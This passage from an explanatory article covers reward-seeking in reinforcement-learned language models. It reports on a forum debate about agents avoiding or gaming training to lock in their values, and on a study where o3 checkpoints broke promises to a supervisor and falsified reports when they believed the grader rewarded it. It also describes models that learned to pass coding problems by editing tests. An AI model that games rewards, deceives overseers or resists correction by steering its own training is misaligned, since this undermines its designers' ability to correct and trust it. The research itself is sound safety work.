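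Another commenter doubts that this would work when the mismatch is small but constant. If people rate an agent's answers, the agent can almost always do slightly better by thinking about what the raters will like than by thinking only about what is true or useful. It therefore can't stay in situations where reward-seeking has no advantage, and each update favours reward-seeking a little. The first commenter replies that the details of the algorithm matter. Regularisation, for instance, might favour one policy even though another earned slightly more reward.

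The toy policy suggests that both may be right, about different kinds of mismatch. Suppose both concepts are at full strength, and in a fraction $d$ of decisions one action completes the task while the other earns the reward. If the agent takes the rewarded action in those cases with probability $q$, they raise $w_R$ and lower $w_T$ at a rate of

$$d\,q(1-q)$$

If 5 per cent of decisions are conflicts ($d = 0.05$) and the agent takes the rewarded action in a tenth of them ($q = 0.1$), the rate is 0.0045. The other 95 per cent of decisions strengthen both weights, but at a rate of only about 0.00095 if the agent already gets 99.9 per cent of them right. The conflicts then have more influence than all the other decisions, and they push the agent towards the grader. But if the agent takes the rewarded action in only one conflict in a million, the rate falls to about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Avoidance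 can therefore protect an agent from a reward button that it never touches, but it gives little protection against flattering answers that the agent keeps producing by chance.

An agent that wants to protect its values from training might either avoid reward or seek it. Suppose it likes raspberries and expects training to reward it for collecting blueberries. It might avoid blueberries so that training can't teach it to like them. Or it might collect as many as possible so that training doesn't change it, and go back to raspberries later. According to the forum discussion, the better strategy depends on what the update acts on. The agent protects its values by scoring well if training keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward. But if each update strengthens the motives behind a rewarded action, the agent does better to refuse rewards for things it doesn't want.

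Either way, the designers may lose the chance to correct it. Suppose a customer-service agent has come to value closing complaints, but its designers wanted it to solve customers' problems. If it steers away from the cases that would reveal the difference, training can't fix the mistake. The commenter with the anvil example is glad that agents might avoid wireheading this way, but unhappy that they might also lock in their values before those values match what the designers want. Experiments in 2026 showed that researchers can train language models to hold back exploration during reinforcement learning, so this kind of avoidance is no longer purely hypothetical.

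The agent has only limited control over its exploration, though. Developers choose the tasks and the sampling temperature, and they can start a rollout in the middle of a situation the agent would otherwise avoid. The agent would also have to avoid the reward nearly every time, because a few lapses in a long training run could start to change it.

### Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs

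If a reward-seeker acts on its beliefs about the grader, changing those beliefs should change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested models this way.

Simply stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise a test. One model chose what users wanted on the grounds that graders would reward this. Another treated the stated grader preference as a trap. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. In a typical comparison:

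1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. They describe another in which users prefer explicit loops, which do the same job in several lines.
2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model they are testing on both sets. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
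4. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses list comprehensions.

If $R$ is the share of solutions that use list comprehensions, the result is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the user's. The documents describe only what graders and users prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model can't copy behaviour from them.

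The researchers included the opposing preference because, in early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models assumed that others shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began using them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers plausibly attribute this to weak training and the original model's preference for the grader, but the method still failed to identify a known target in some tests.

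### Results for o3 and GPT-OSS

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Results changed comparatively little in contests that didn't involve the grader, such as users against European law, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

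Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can then finish the job only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
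|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of the model breaking the promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. At the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint on a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

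The late model already broke promises about 87 per cent of the time before the fine-tuning, so that figure doesn't mean that the documents taught it to do so. The 9 per cent figure is more informative. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its word and left the task unfinished, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. A model that cared only about finishing tasks would not have done this.

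That is close to the choice in Turner's definition, where an agent gives up the task for the sake of reward. But the model didn't tamper with a reward signal or try to, so the result doesn't meet Turner's later test. It also doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake. Still, beliefs about the grader came to matter more in this run, which counts against the broader expectation that reinforcement learning will mostly strengthen thoughts about the task.

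Training that rewards hacking seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding problems, and both had learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these versions with the original models on short Python tasks. They measured the gap in the use of list comprehensions, averaged over cases that set the grader against users, against leadership and against European law. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi.

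The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the GPT-OSS model had apparently learned something more general than a trick for editing tests. The smaller effect in Kimi is harder to interpret. Redwood's researchers had the impression that Kimi was slower to become a reward-seeker, but the documents were also about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

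Evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests the model was using the representation to earn reward.

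### How far the measurements reach

Each measurement requires fine-tuning, which produces a slightly different model from the one under study. The researchers assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks. They also had to revise the documents and training method many times before the results became reliable. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not seek reward, or it may not have recalled the documents while coding.

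Most of the tasks were short and simple, and the evidence for an increase during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run. Differences between the sets of documents could make any one gap too large or too small. These differences are less likely to explain the change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

The most important limit is that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87 and 9 per cent figures aren't estimates for the o3 that people used. Safety training might have made the model keep its promises whatever it believed about the grader. Or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty in tasks like this one, and left it just as likely to lie where it believed the grader didn't reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues consider this second outcome a real possibility, and cite earlier work in which training against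 scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.
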